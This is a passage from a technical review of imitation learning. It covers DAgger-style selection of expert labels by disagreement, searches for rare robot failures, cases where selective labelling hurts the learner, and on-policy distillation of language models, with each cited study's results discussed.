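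High entropy can also be harmless. Suppose the arm is approaching the shelf and the router gives 47.5% each to approaching and lining up, with the rest spread over the other three phases. The arm is probably moving from one phase to the next. If the router gives the same split to approaching and returning, something is wrong. The entropy is 0.567 in both cases, on a scale from 0 to 1.

MoE-DAgger uses the known order of the phases to tell the two apart. It ignores high entropy during a normal move to the next phase, but calls the expert if the entropy stays high at any other time, the move takes longer than 1.5 seconds, or the router keeps favouring an earlier phase.

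To compare gates fairly, Heo and colleagues recorded 50 rollouts per shelf without human help and replayed all of them through each gate. The learner failed in 65 of the 100 rollouts. It collided with something in 7, never touched the cube in 23, and pushed the cube but not far enough in 35. Each gate selected the 25 rollouts per shelf that it scored as most in need of help. A failure counted as covered only if the gate's first request came during the phases in which that kind of failure develops.

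Two of the other gates measure disagreement. One uses an ensemble of three networks. The other relies on the learner predicting a series of actions at every step, so that successive predictions overlap, and measures how much they differ for the same moment. Heo and colleagues give exact counts without intervals; the 95% intervals in the table come from applying Wilson's formula to those counts.

| Gate | Collisions covered, of 7 | No contact covered, of 23 | Short pushes covered, of 35 |
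|---|---|---|---|
| Entropy alone | 1 (3–51%) | 0 (0–14%) | 0 (0–10%) |
| Ensemble disagreement | 6 (49–97%) | 14 (41–78%) | 10 (16–45%) |
| Disagreement between overlapping predictions | 6 (49–97%) | 19 (63–93%) | 11 (19–48%) |
| MoE-DAgger | 7 (65–100%) | 21 (73–98%) | 12 (21–51%) |

The entropy gate did badly because it usually triggered requests for help too early, during the normal move from approaching to lining up. The other three covered nearly all the collisions, the rarest failure, but only about a third of the short pushes, the most common. Coverage depended less on how often a failure occurred than on whether it disturbed the signal. A push that stops a little early may be hard for the learner to distinguish from a good one.

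MoE-DAgger's totals support this. Of the 50 rollouts it chose, 48 were failures. These must have included 18 to 20 of the 35 short pushes, about as many as a random half of the rollouts would contain, and in six to eight of those pushes its first request came at the wrong time. The three better gates differ by only one collision, which is too small a difference to rank them.

Heo and colleagues then used each method to collect about two minutes of human control per shelf, retrained the learners and ran each method's learners 100 times. They included a random baseline, which picked a phase in advance and called the person when the learner reached it. A few rollouts failed in other ways, so some rows add up to slightly less than 100.

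| Added data | Successes | Collisions | Movement finished, cube not over the line |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50 | 15 | 35 |
| Extra full demonstrations | 52 | 14 | 34 |
| Random requests | 61 | 9 | 30 |
| Entropy alone | 57 | 15 | 28 |
| Person decides when to take over | 70 | 2 | 25 |
| Ensemble disagreement | 76 | 1 | 21 |
| Disagreement between overlapping predictions | 77 | 0 | 21 |
| MoE-DAgger | 81 | 0 | 18 |

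This is good evidence that a selective method can reach a less common failure. With the same amount of human control, random requests left nine collisions, while one disagreement gate left one and the other left none. The 95% interval is roughly 5% to 16% for nine in 100, and 0% to 4% for none. The other failures also fell, but were much further from being eliminated.

Each method collected only one set of corrections per shelf, so part of the difference between methods may come from which rollouts each set happened to include. Collisions were also not very rare, occurring in 7 of the original learner's 100 recorded rollouts and 15 of its 100 test rollouts. A failure that occurs in 1% of rollouts would probably not have appeared often enough to measure. MoE-DAgger's lead over the gate based on overlapping predictions could be chance, since it was 2 points on the lower shelf and 6 on the upper,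 and both intervals include zero.

### Searching for failures on purpose

Random rollouts reveal each failure mode only as often as it occurs. When running thousands of rollouts would take too long, a guided search may find rare failures sooner.

In *Specification-Guided Data Aggregation for Semantically Aware Imitation Learning*, a user lists yes-or-no properties that matter in a drive, such as whether the car collided or broke the speed limit. Three properties give eight possible combinations. The algorithm searches for environments that produce the combinations with the fewest examples so far, and learns from each attempt which conditions tend to produce which combination. If many attempts at one combination fail, it puts more effort into the others.

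The algorithm then favours environments where it predicts that the learner and the expert will end in different combinations of outcomes. It makes these predictions from pairs of rollouts in the previous round, so it doesn't have to run the expert in every environment first. At a simulated four-way intersection, the resulting learner imitated its expert more accurately than learners trained on environments chosen in other ways, especially in unlikely but important situations. However, the search can target only outcomes that someone listed in advance, and a single outcome such as "collided" may cover failures with quite different causes.

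In *RoboMD*, Sagar, Duan and colleagues (2024) trained a second agent to look for changes in lighting, colour or objects that make a robot fail. The agent earns a reward for each failure, minus a penalty for repeating the same change, which discourages it from exploiting a single weakness. It searches a learned map of images and descriptions instead of running the robot each time. Its reward shrinks with distance from cases with known results, so it is better at finding variations on known failures than entirely new ones.

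When Sagar and colleagues retrained a lifting policy on the failures their agent ranked highest, its accuracy rose from 67.9% to 92.8%. Retraining on one kind of failure gave 71.3%, on four kinds 80.0%, and on all known failures 85.5%, though that last dataset was about seven times as large as the selected one. This suggests that which failures they chose mattered more than how much data they used, but the comparison is unclear because they label the 85.5% result as all failures in their table and describe it as a random selection in the text.

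A search can also change the objects. *Geometric Red-Teaming for Robotic Manipulation* (Goel, Wang and colleagues, 2025) bends and stretches a digital model of an object, tests many variants in simulation, keeps those on which the policy does worst and alters them again. Limits on the changes keep the shapes plausible. On a real arm, some of these shapes cut success from 90% to as little as 22.5%. Further training on a particular shape raised success on it by up to 60 percentage points without harming performance on the original object. That training used reinforcement learning, in which the robot improves by trial and error, whereas an imitation learner would first need an expert who can handle the altered shape.

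Records from robots already in use are another source of failures to study. *Unsupervised Discovery of Failure Taxonomies from Deployment Logs* (Gupta, Ciftci and Bansal, 2025) uses a model to describe each failure from camera images, then groups the descriptions. On a test set of kitchen failures, the groups matched all eight categories that people had defined. Failures that fit no group go on a separate list, which may contain rare modes.

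Gupta and colleagues used the groups to decide where an indoor robot needed more demonstrations, such as near blank walls and thin objects. Adding 40,000 samples from those places cut its failure rate from 46% to 18%, compared with 34% when the same number were collected uniformly. However, they give no failure rates for individual modes. They also describe the result as an improvement in places where the robot had often failed, and a test concentrated in those places would favour the targeted data.

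People can be wrong about which failures to search for. In *Human-Robot Copilot for Data-Efficient Imitation Learning*, Yan, Gongye and colleagues (2026) had a robot fit a disk onto a pole with 2 mm to spare. The robot failed more often at picking up the disk than at inserting it, although the insertion looked harder. Adding 25 full demonstrations barely changed its pickup success rate, from 70% to 68%, while adding 25 short corrections from moments when the robot was struggling raised it to 90%.

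On real hardware, researchers may get only one chance to collect a correction for a rare failure. Yan and colleagues couldn't reliably recreate failures that occurred while the robot was working, so the operator had to get each correction right the first time. At the default control setting, the operator completed the disk task in only about 40% of attempts. The operator succeeded more often with a setting that made the robot move half as far as the operator's hand.

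A deliberate search doesn't show how often the failures it finds happen in practice. It might find 30 failures with odd shapes and three in dim light, even if the robot works in dim light every evening and never encounters the odd shapes. Dividing demonstrations according to how often each failure happens therefore still requires a random sample of rollouts. A few hundred rollouts give a rough frequency for failure modes that occur in about 1% or more of them, but for rarer modes someone has to judge how likely the conditions that cause them are.

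## When does selecting by disagreement make the learner worse?

Selecting by disagreement concentrates the expert's labels on a small part of the task. This works if the expert's answers there are good and the learner can learn from them. Otherwise, disagreement stays high after labeling, and more of the labeling budget goes to the same part of the task. The learner can also get worse at the cases that get few labels.

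### Disagreement that more labels can't remove

Suppose a robot has to get around an obstacle, and the expert goes left (−1) or right (+1) with equal probability. As before, a learner that minimises squared error predicts the average of the two routes, which is 0. Its squared error is 1 whichever way the expert goes next, and a thousand more labels would not reduce it.

In general, if a* is the expert's action in state s,

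E[(π(s) − a*)²] = (π(s) − E[a*])² + Var(a*).

More labels can bring the learner's action π(s) closer to the expert's average action E[a*], but they can't reduce the spread of the expert's own actions, Var(a*), because that spread doesn't depend on the learner.

The waste grows as the learner improves. Suppose a pool of 1,000 states includes 50 forks like this one, and a rule samples states in proportion to squared disagreement.

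| Stage of training | Average score of the 950 ordinary states | Score of each fork | Share of queries that go to forks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 0.20 | 1 | 21% |
| Late | 0.01 | 1 | 84% |

A learner that can represent two routes, such as a diffusion policy, avoids driving into the obstacle. But the disagreement score may also have to change. If the learner correctly gives left and right a probability of 50% each, its logarithmic loss on every new label is still ln 2 (about 0.69), so a rule based on loss would keep choosing the fork. Comparing the learner's probabilities with the expert's, as Xue and colleagues did, gives a disagreement of 0.

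Often the expert supplies only single actions, not probabilities. Querying it twice in the same state then gives an estimate of Var(a*), which equals half the average squared difference between two independent answers. At the fork, the two answers differ by 2 half the time and otherwise agree, so the average squared difference is 2 and the variance is 1. Subtracting this variance from the score leaves 0. The second query is worth making only in states that recur.

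Asking the expert twice doesn't help on tasks like the cluttered table, where the expert acts on information the learner lacks. The formula still applies if you take the spread over all the situations the learner can't tell apart.

*Aero-VPA* (Lee, 2026) measured how often an expert's commands would send a drone into space that its camera didn't show, in simulated forests. The expert plans with a complete map, while the drone's camera covers only 73 degrees in front of it. On the expert's own flights, 3.7% of its commands pointed where the camera couldn't see or had no valid depth reading. When the expert labeled states that the learner had reached, the figure was 34%, about nine times as high.

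The remedy is to give the learner the missing information or to restrict the expert to what the learner can observe. Lee added a safety layer that stores the last 15 seconds of depth readings and overrides dangerous commands. It raised one learner's success rate from 21.1% to 52.2% without new labels. The layer also slows the drone and backs it away from obstacles, so the memory may not account for all of the improvement.

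Conflicting demonstrations may harm the learner even if it can represent both ways of doing the task. *Learning to Fold* (Larchenko, 2026) describes an entry to a robot garment-folding contest. In half of the real demonstrations with shorts, the garment was turned by 180 degrees, and the real demonstrations with short-sleeved tops began with a different sleeve from the simulated ones. Larchenko judged that this variety hurt performance in the short run, although the policy could generate more than one kind of movement.

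### When the expert is wrong

When the learner and expert disagree, the expert may be the one that is wrong. Suppose a task has two possible actions, one of them right in each state, and the expert is wrong in 2% of states, independently of the learner. The two disagree whenever exactly one of them is wrong.

| Learner's error rate | Share of states with a disagreement | Share of those where the expert is wrong |
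|---|---|---|
| 10% | 11.6% | 16% |
| 2% | 3.9% | 50% |
| 1% | 3.0% | 67% |

A filter that keeps only disagreements raises the share of wrong labels as the learner improves, until most of the new labels train it to make mistakes. With uniform sampling from the same states, that share would be 2% at every stage.

*Spatial Reasoning and Planning for Deep Embodied Agents* (2024) describes the expert's accuracy as an upper limit on a DAgger learner's performance. A learner can sometimes exceed that limit if the expert's mistakes are scattered at random, because correct labels outnumber wrong ones in similar states. A disagreement filter discards many of those correct labels.

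Experts also tend to do worse in the situations a struggling learner gets into. In Lee's first round of data collection, the expert took control whenever a safety rule detected trouble, but 28 of 201 flights crashed. In the simulated round of the folding contest, Larchenko built a tool for correcting the robot's failures by remote control. By the time the tool worked, the policy folded better than Larchenko could through the simulator, so the corrections were of little use. The same approach worked well on the real robot, where taking over was easier.

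For start conditions, a direct remedy is to keep a demonstration only if the expert succeeds. But a successful recording can still contain bad actions, because it may include the mistake that the expert had to correct. Liufu, Guo and colleagues (2026) tested this in *RePO-VLA* with a two-armed robot that folds towels. Each recovery recording began with something going wrong and ended with a correction. They ran each trained policy ten times under ordinary conditions.

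| Training data | Successes in 10 attempts |
|---|---|
| Successful demonstrations only | 4 |
| Demonstrations and complete recovery recordings | 0 |
| Demonstrations and only the corrective part of each recording | 4 |

Standard DAgger avoids this problem because the expert relabels every state, so the learner's mistakes never become training targets. The drop from four successes to none is fairly weak evidence (p ≈ 0.09 by an exact test), but the mechanism is plausible. Cutting out the mistakes prevented the apparent harm but did not improve on the original four successes. On a pouring task, though, the policy trained on corrective parts succeeded six times out of ten, compared with three for the policy trained without them.

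Liufu and colleagues also tried keeping the complete recordings and giving every moment a score between 0 and 1. Corrections scored 1 and the actions that led to the failure scored 0. The policy received the score as an input during training, and the researchers always set it to 1 at test time. With four times as much recovery data, the policy succeeded at the towel task 7 times out of 10 with the scores and 2 times out of 10 without them.

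### Too much weight on hard cases

Even perfect labels can be a poor use of the budget if they concern cases that seldom arise. Suppose a learner succeeds from 80% of easy starts and 20% of hard ones. A week of demonstrations could raise its success rate to 90% on easy starts or to 50% on hard ones. If nine in ten test starts are easy, demonstrating easy starts adds 9 percentage points to overall success and demonstrating hard ones adds 3. If half of the test starts are hard, the gains are 5 and 15 points respectively.

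Larchenko had to make this choice with little more than a week to prepare for the contest's real-robot final. The entry had already won the simulated round against 61 other teams. On the real robot, Larchenko took over whenever the policy started to fail, as in HG-DAgger. These takeovers determined how often training used each recorded frame:

- Frames in which Larchenko was correcting the robot had the highest weight.
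- Frames in which the policy was acting, far from any takeover, had a low weight.
- In the five seconds before a takeover, the weight fell to zero, so that the policy wouldn't learn the moves that had caused the trouble.

Larchenko focused on the hardest starting positions and later wrote that this may have been a mistake. The starts in the final were mostly easier than expected, and Larchenko suspects that practising clean folds from easy starts would have scored higher.

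This is one person's judgement, without a controlled comparison. The entry came second with 865 points, 30 behind the winner, and other problems could explain the gap, such as the wrong joint-angle units used in most of the real-robot data and training until two days before the deadline. The judgement is also about how to spend a week collecting data, and it isn't evidence that the frame weights harmed the policy. Larchenko still counts short corrections among the project's most useful tools.

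In the simulated round, Larchenko had used a milder preference for hard cases. The chance of drawing a demonstration of a given garment was proportional to e^(3(1 − p)), where p was the policy's success rate on that garment. The final success rates were 70% for short-sleeved tops and 93.5% for shorts. At those rates, demonstrations of the tops are drawn about twice as often as demonstrations of the shorts, so the policy still trains on plenty of examples of the easier garment.

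An older driving study found a clearer case of harm. In *Exploring Data Aggregation in Policy Learning for Vision-based Urban Autonomous Driving*, Prakash, Behl and colleagues (2020) trained a learner to drive through dense simulated traffic. They compared several criteria for choosing states from the learner's own driving, including the variance of its dropout predictions and the difference between its braking and the expert's.

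The *Supplementary Material for Exploring Data Aggregation in Policy Learning* reports that choosing states by variance added so many in which the expert braked that the learner became overly cautious and often ran out of time. Choosing by the difference between the learner's and the expert's braking, which measures their actual disagreement, gave the best results in new towns and weather. Prakash and colleagues think this worked better because it produced a more even mix of braking, turning and driving straight.

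### Later rounds that don't help

In Lee's drone study, more rounds of data aggregation didn't always produce a better learner. The behaviour-cloned drone had a median error of only 0.02 metres per second on the expert's flights, but it failed all 60 of its test missions. The drone first completed missions after one round of DAgger. The table gives results for 180 missions per learner, without the safety layer.

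| Learner | Successful missions | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Round 1 | 38 | 21.1% |
| Round 2 | 23 | 12.8% |
| Round 3, last command hidden | 20 | 11.1% |
| Round 3, last command and speed hidden | 24 | 13.3% |
| Round 3, both hidden in half of the training frames | 28 | 15.6% |
| Round 3, key frames weighted | 28 | 15.6% |

The four versions of round 3 were meant to stop the learner from copying its last command. The learner receives that command as an input, and on the expert's flights each command is nearly always close to the one before. Copying therefore gives a very low training error, but a drone that only copies never corrects its course. Lee confirmed the copying by swapping inputs between frames. Replacing the last command changed the cloned learner's output by 0.85 metres per second, while replacing the camera image changed it by 0.01.

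Key-frame weighting favours frames where repetition gives the wrong answer. It draws each frame with probability proportional to

min(1 + ‖a* − ā‖ / 0.1, 10),

where a* is the expert's next velocity command and ā is the last command sent, both in metres per second. This is a kind of action disagreement, measured between the expert and an imaginary policy that only repeats itself. A difference of 0.02 gives a weight of 1.2, and a difference of 0.5 gives a weight of 6. The weighting didn't break the habit. Swapping the last command still changed the learner's output by 0.88 metres per second.

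These results don't show that the weighting did harm. The key-frame learner had slightly more successes than the round 2 learner. It had fewer than the round 1 learner, but that difference could easily be chance (p = 0.164). The experiment had no ordinary round 3 learner for comparison. Lee also gave DAgger frames three times the weight of demonstrations for the other learners but equal weight for the key-frame learner, so two things changed at once.

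The evidence that round 2 was worse than round 1 is a little stronger (p = 0.03). However, Lee trained each learner only once, and this test accounts for chance in the missions but not in the training, so the round 1 learner may have come from a lucky training run. A safer conclusion is that two more rounds brought no visible improvement. In every round Lee measured, the learners' commands differed from the expert's by about 0.5 metres per second on states from the learners' own flights.

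Success during data collection, by contrast, rose from 73.6% in the first round to 94.0% in the third, but the expert was flying more than a third of the time. Researchers have to test the learner alone to tell whether a round has helped, and be prepared to keep an earlier version if it hasn't, as DAgger's final validation step allows.

Prakash and colleagues also saw DAgger's performance start to fall after its second round, even in the town where it had trained. Their version added driving data without selecting critical states, so selection can't be the cause. They explain that most of the added data showed the car driving straight in its lane, so rare situations made up a shrinking share of the dataset. They used a selective rule to try to fix this.

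When the learner stopped improving, Larchenko went back to a version from a few days earlier and trained it on everything collected since. Larchenko did this three times in the simulated round and found that the learner reliably started improving again, but did not run a controlled test. Khanal and colleagues retrain from scratch after each round, which is a stricter version of the same idea.

### Labelled but not learned

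A selection rule can find a rare failure and get it labelled correctly, but the learner may still not learn from it. In *When a Verified World Model Still Loses*, Aguilar Martín (2026) asked language models to write a program that reproduces the rules of a board game. A planner then used the program to choose its moves. The program corresponds to the learner's policy, and the true rules correspond to the expert because they give the right next position for any move.

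The instructions left out one rule, that the player with more material wins when a game reaches its move limit. This rule decides only 2.5% of random games but about half of the games between competent players. Aguilar Martín tried several ways of supplying examples, including three rounds of DAgger in which the flawed program played against itself and the true rules labelled the positions it reached. The planner then played against an opponent that used the true rules, so an even match would score about 50%.

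| Examples of the missing rule | Rule learned? | Score against the opponent |
|---|---|---|
| None | No | 28% |
| 3 to 11, from DAgger | No | 28% to 42% |
| 54, from real games | No | 35% (smaller model), 42% (larger model) |
| 120, from artificial positions | No | 35% (smaller model), 5% (larger model) |
| 120, and the rule stated in words | Yes | 53% |

The DAgger data exposed the error, because the program no longer matched all of the examples. But the language model never inferred the rule that explained the mismatches. Selecting by disagreement would therefore keep returning to these positions, as it does at a fork, even though the right answer here is always the same. Stating the rule in words solved the problem on the first attempt.

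The artificial positions did the most damage. They couldn't arise in real play, and the larger model broke correct parts of the program while trying to fit them. Its accuracy on the game's positions fell to 0.4%. Anyone who constructs difficult start conditions for a learner should therefore check that those conditions can occur in the task.

The evidence is limited to one rule in one game, with one program per condition and 30 or 40 games for each score. The 95% interval for a score of 28% runs from 16% to 43%, so the small differences between rows mean little. Aguilar Martín also read the code and found a clearer result, that none of the programs written without being given the rule contained it. The language models saw the examples in their instructions rather than being retrained on them. A robot policy that trains on 54 corrections might learn more from them, or it might need the missing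 information in another form, such as an extra sensor.

### Old data, repeat queries and easy cases

Some safeguards help whatever the cause of the trouble. One is to draw some of the queries uniformly from the whole pool, which limits the worst-case harm in theory. This also helps in the example with 50 forks, where 84% of queries went to the forks late in training. If 20% of queries are drawn uniformly, the forks' share falls to 68% and the share left for ordinary states doubles from 16% to 32%, though most queries are still wasted on the forks.

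A cap on repeat queries deals with the forks more directly. Suppose the expert has 500 queries left and the rule may ask about each fork at most three times. The forks then use at most 150 queries instead of about 420, leaving at least 350 for everything else. When states are continuous, the learner rarely meets the same one twice, so the cap has to apply to groups of similar states. It should also allow for cases that are hard but learnable, for example by continuing past three labels only if the disagreement in that group has fallen.

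Replaying old data protects skills that the selected data no longer cover. Prakash and colleagues started with 10 hours of expert driving and kept the training set at that size by removing a random piece of the original driving for every new state they added. In each round, the learner drove for about 15 hours, and they selected the critical states using a threshold on the score. They set the threshold so that the first round yielded about two hours of new data, then left it unchanged. They stopped when a round yielded less than half an hour of new data.

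For example, if four rounds added 2, 1.5, 1 and 0.5 hours, half of the training set would still be the original driving. The complete method raised the success rate by 16% over the best earlier system and reached 87% of the expert's performance. Because it changed both the selection and the storage of data, this result doesn't show how much the old data contributed.

Larchenko used fixed shares instead. For the real robot, each training batch was 60% clean demonstrations from the organisers, 30% Larchenko's own recordings and corrections, and 10% old simulated successes, included mainly to prevent forgetting. In Prakash and colleagues' system, the share of expert driving shrinks with every round.

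None of these safeguards guarantees that the learner will still handle easy cases, so researchers have to test those cases separately. In the towel experiment, one version of Liufu and colleagues' method succeeded in 3 of 10 ordinary attempts and 3 of 10 attempts in which someone disturbed the robot, while the original policy succeeded in 4 and 2. Both have an overall success rate of 30%, which would hide a decline in ordinary folding and an improvement in recovery if the differences were real.

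In the driving study, Prakash and colleagues' method also did worse than a behaviour-cloned learner in some conditions. In a new town with new weather, it completed 91 of 250 drives, compared with 64 for the behaviour-cloned learner. But on wet roads at sunset it completed 3 of 25 drives, compared with 7, and in soft rain at sunset it completed 5 of 25, compared with 9.

Differences this small could be chance, and ruling out a modest loss takes far more attempts. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in success rate from 90% to 85% on easy cases, researchers need about 700 independent test rollouts for each learner. Running that many is easy in most simulators but slow on a real robot. Testing both learners from the same start conditions usually reduces the number needed.

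## Does the method work for language models that learn from a stronger model?

The method partly works for language models. They learn well when a stronger model scores text they wrote themselves, and in one matched test, training on tokens chosen by disagreement worked better than training on tokens chosen at random. Choosing tokens this way reduces training effort but not the number of expert labels. Choosing whole tasks by disagreement has not reliably beaten choosing them at random.

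A language model writes one *token* (a word or part of a word) at a time. The state is the text so far, and the action is the next token. For an agent that uses tools, the action can also be a whole turn, such as reasoning followed by a command. The start condition is the *prompt*, the text that sets the task. The expert is a larger or better-trained model, which most papers call the teacher. The teacher can usually give a probability for every possible next token, so action disagreement is the difference between its probability distribution and the learner's.

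### Reverse KL and on-policy distillation

The usual measure is the *reverse Kullback–Leibler divergence*, or reverse KL:

KL(π ‖ π*) = Σ π(v | s) · ln[π(v | s) / π*(v | s)],

where the sum runs over all possible next tokens v. It is zero if the learner and the expert give every token the same probability. *Forward KL* swaps π and π*.

Suppose a text about ice cubes in a hot frying pan can continue with only two tokens, "stay" or "melt". The learner gives them 90% and 10%, and the expert gives them 20% and 80%. The reverse KL is

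0.9 × ln(0.9/0.2) + 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.8) ≈ 1.354 − 0.208 ≈ 1.15.

An estimate that takes less compute uses only the token the learner writes. It is 1.50 if the learner writes "stay" and −2.08 if it writes "melt". These estimates average 1.15 over many attempts, but any single estimate is noisy.

In *on-policy distillation*, the learner writes an answer, the expert scores every token, and training moves the learner's probabilities towards the expert's. Thinking Machines Lab's *On-Policy Distillation* names DAgger as an inspiration. Both methods get the expert's judgement on every state the learner reaches and normally weight those states equally. The main differences are that on-policy distillation trains on fresh text instead of a growing dataset, and that the expert scores the learner's token instead of writing its own.

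Even when every token has the same weight, a token on which the two models agree adds almost nothing to the loss. Li, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying On-Policy Distillation*, found that the 20% of positions with the highest reverse KL contributed 94% of the loss. So ordinary on-policy distillation already concentrates on disagreement without a selection rule.

It also takes less computation than reinforcement learning. Thinking Machines Lab cites results from the Qwen3 team, who used it to reach 74.4% on a set of competition problems with 1,800 hours of graphics-processor time. Reinforcement learning took 17,920 hours to reach 67.6%.

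In an example from the same post, a learner treated a trick question about ice cubes in a frying pan as plain arithmetic and did not account for the ice melting. The expert's scores penalised the tokens that began each wrong line of reasoning, but not the wrong final answer, which was predictable from the text before it. The same thing happens with Ross and Bagnell's car once it has gone over the cliff.

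### DAgger for software agents

Li, Qiang and colleagues (*Revisiting DAgger in the Era of LLM-Agents*, 2026) trained agents to fix reported bugs in real software projects. They used DAgger, treating each whole turn as one action, and the expert took a smaller share of the turns as training went on. The labels are turns written by the expert, so this works even when the expert's probabilities are unavailable.

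In a variant modelled on AggreVaTe, the learner took the first turns and the expert completed the task, and the learner's share of the turns grew over time. Both versions are meant to help a weak learner that would otherwise get stuck early and leave the expert labelling hopeless attempts.

The table shows the share of 466 test tasks that each agent solved. The learners had 4 billion and 8 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers in a network. *Supervised fine-tuning* here means behaviour cloning on the expert's successful rollouts.

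| Training | 4-billion learner | 8-billion learner |
|---|---|---|
| None | 11.2% | 7.7% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 22.9% | 23.4% |
| On-policy distillation | 23.4% | 26.2% |
| Learner starts, expert completes | 24.5% | 27.3% |
| Learner and expert mixed turn by turn | 27.3% | 29.8% |

Turn-by-turn mixing beat on-policy distillation by 3.9 and 3.6 points. With 466 tasks, the standard error of each difference is about 3 points, so neither result is convincing alone, though both favor mixing.

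Li, Qiang and colleagues also compared the smaller learners on 100 of the tasks, using equal numbers of training samples. At 3,000 samples, turn-by-turn mixing solved 20% and on-policy distillation 13%. At the largest budget, mixing solved 26% and supervised fine-tuning 19%. These gaps are only slightly larger than their standard errors of 5 to 6 points.

The reverse KL on text the learner had written is a more direct sign that mixing reduced covariate shift. Under supervised fine-tuning, it fell from about 0.27 to 0.10 and then rose to 0.126. With either form of mixing, it stayed near 0.10.

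The study tests which states the labels should come from. It doesn't test selection by disagreement, because both DAgger versions label every turn and give every label a weight of 1. The comparison with on-policy distillation also changes several things at once, including who acts during the rollout and the form of the labels. The expert needs more compute to write a full turn in every state than to score existing text, so two methods with the same number of samples can use different amounts of expert compute.

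### Training on only some of the tokens

*DIAL-OPD* (Zhao, Xin and colleagues, 2026) compared rules for selecting training tokens. A 4-billion-parameter expert scored every token in the learner's answers to mathematics problems, and each rule then kept the same share of the tokens for training.

Their simplest rule keeps the tokens with the largest score |ln π*(v) − ln π(v)|, which measures how many times more likely a token is under one model than under the other. The score doesn't account for whether the token is likely under either model, so learner and expert probabilities of 0.08 and 0.8 give the same score, 2.30, as probabilities of 0.0001 and 0.001.

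When the rule kept a tenth of the tokens, 21% of those kept had a probability of at most 1% under both models, and these accounted for half of the selection's total disagreement. Zhao and colleagues replaced these unlikely tokens with the next-highest-scoring ones, and accuracy on one benchmark rose from 25.6% to 38.4%. Removing the same number of selected tokens at random helped less.

Their improved score is

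|ln π*(v) − ln π(v)|^(1−β) × |π*(v) − π(v)|^β,

where β here sets how much the absolute probabilities count. With β = 1 the score is just the gap between the two probabilities, which is 0.72 for the first pair above and 0.0009 for the second. The table gives average accuracy on seven mathematics benchmarks with β = 1.

| Tokens used for training | 0.6-billion learner | 1.7-billion learner |
|---|---|---|
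| All | 19.4% | 32.1% |
| Random 20% | 9.4% | 10.6% |
| 20% with the largest probability gap | 19.9% | 34.1% |
| Random 40% | 17.5% | 27.5% |
| 40% with the largest probability gap | 24.7% | 35.4% |

Choosing tokens by measured disagreement beat choosing at random from the same tokens by 7 to 24 points. The robot and driving studies lacked this matched test.

The leads over training on all tokens are much smaller, at 0.5 to 5.3 points. Dropping tokens may not be the main reason for them, since an existing method that keeps every token but limits extreme scores reached 23.8% and 34.1%, close to the best results in the table.

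Zhao and colleagues also argue that a small learner does better with fewer tokens, no matter how those tokens are chosen. In an early experiment, a learner trained on a random 80% of the tokens scored 38.4% on one benchmark, against 30.2% for one trained on all of them, and every random share from 40% up beat the full set. In their main results, however, a learner trained on a random 40% did slightly worse on the same benchmark than one trained on all tokens (33.7% against 35.9%).

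All these rules filter the data after the expert has labelled it, so they can save memory during training but don't reduce the number of labels the expert must provide. In *TIP*, Xu, Sang and colleagues (2026) cut peak memory from 72 to 38 gigabytes by training on half of the tokens, chosen based on the learner's uncertainty.

Xu and colleagues also found that selecting tokens by divergence alone worked poorly when they kept few tokens. A learner trained on the 10% of tokens with the highest reverse KL scored 74.3% on a mathematics benchmark, compared with 76.7% for one trained on all tokens. They then multiplied divergence (forward KL in this case) by a measure of the learner's confidence, to favour tokens where the learner was confident and the expert disagreed. Training on the top 10% by this product gave 76.1%.

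On a travel-planning task, training on the top 20% of tokens by the same score did better than training on all tokens, with 12.6% against 11.7% for one expert and 13.6% against 12.8% for another. One confident mistake, such as booking a closed venue, can ruin a whole plan.

These experiments did not include a comparison with random selection. Zhao and colleagues included one when they tested a rule from *TIP* that combines uncertainty with divergence. The rule beat random selection for both learners, by 1 to 15 points, but never matched training on all tokens.

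### Extra weight where the learner has ruled out the right token

Reverse KL scales the push that training gives each token by the learner's own probability for it, so the push is weak when that probability is very low. Selection can't fix this. Suppose the learner in the frying-pan example gives "melt" a probability of 0.1% instead of 10%. The reverse KL rises from 1.15 to 1.60, but the push on "melt" becomes about 39 times weaker. With forward KL, the push is the expert's probability minus the learner's, so it rises from about 0.7 to 0.8.

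In *Divergence-Routed On-Policy Distillation for Language Models*, Peng, Lv and colleagues (2026) therefore kept reverse KL at every position and added forward KL at the 20% of positions where the models disagreed most. They ranked positions by *Jensen–Shannon divergence*, a symmetric measure based on KL that has an upper limit.

Before training, the expert's probability for the recorded token was at least 0.8 higher than the learner's at 3.8% of the high-disagreement positions examined. That share was 4.5% after ordinary on-policy distillation and 2.8% after the new method.

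Adding forward KL where the two models disagreed raised average accuracy on six benchmarks from 31.6% to 33.4% with the smaller learner and from 44.6% to 45.2% with the larger one. Adding it where either model was most uncertain gave about 32.7% and 44.3%. Choosing positions by disagreement worked better for both learners, but by no more than about a point, and the comparison didn't include a version that adds forward KL at a random 20% of positions.

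### Letting the expert replace a few tokens

Researchers can also test, without training anything, whether disagreement shows where the expert's help is useful. Peng and colleagues had the expert write the next token wherever the divergence between the two models exceeded a threshold, and the learner wrote the rest. The learner alone scored 14.4% and the expert alone scored 60.6%. With the expert writing 9.2% of the tokens, accuracy was 60.3%. Accuracy was 50.0% when positions were chosen by the learner's uncertainty and 37.2% when they were chosen by the expert's.

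Li, Hou and colleagues included a comparison in which the expert replaced the learner's tokens at random positions. They considered only positions where the two models' most likely tokens differed, about 14% of the total. The learner solved 28.4% of problems alone and 36.1% with about 23 random replacements per answer. With a similar number of replacements at the positions with the highest KL divergence, accuracy was 18 percentage points higher than with random ones.

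The advantage comes from many corrections together. On ten problems that the learner had always failed, replacing a single token raised the success rate from 9.9% to 11.3%. A model that used all the tested features could barely predict which single replacements would help, scoring 0.554 where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

Training also does not deliver all of the benefit that these replacements suggest. After on-policy distillation, the learner agreed with the expert at about 35% of the positions where they had originally differed. But it also disagreed at new positions, equal in number to 13% of the original disagreements. Accuracy sometimes stalled or fell while agreement kept rising.

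### What a high divergence can mean

A high divergence can mark a decisive error. In one answer from Xu and colleagues, the learner writes cot B = sin B / cos B, which is upside down. After "cot B = sin", it gives B a probability of 98.2%, while the expert gives 52.4% to A. The cotangents of the three angles in this problem form an arithmetic sequence, so a correct formula can begin that way:

cot B = (sin A cos C + cos A sin C) / (2 sin A sin C).

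Writing A instead of B could therefore have rescued the derivation.

A harmless choice of words can produce the same score. *Reinforcing What the Student Has Learned* (2026) reports that differences in wording or formatting get large weights even when the learner has expressed the same mathematical idea. Xu and colleagues count another example as a confident error, but it may also be a harmless choice. The learner repeats the variable k from the question with a probability of 99.8%. The expert gives the number 2 a probability of 49.9%, but it also gives k a probability of 30.3%.

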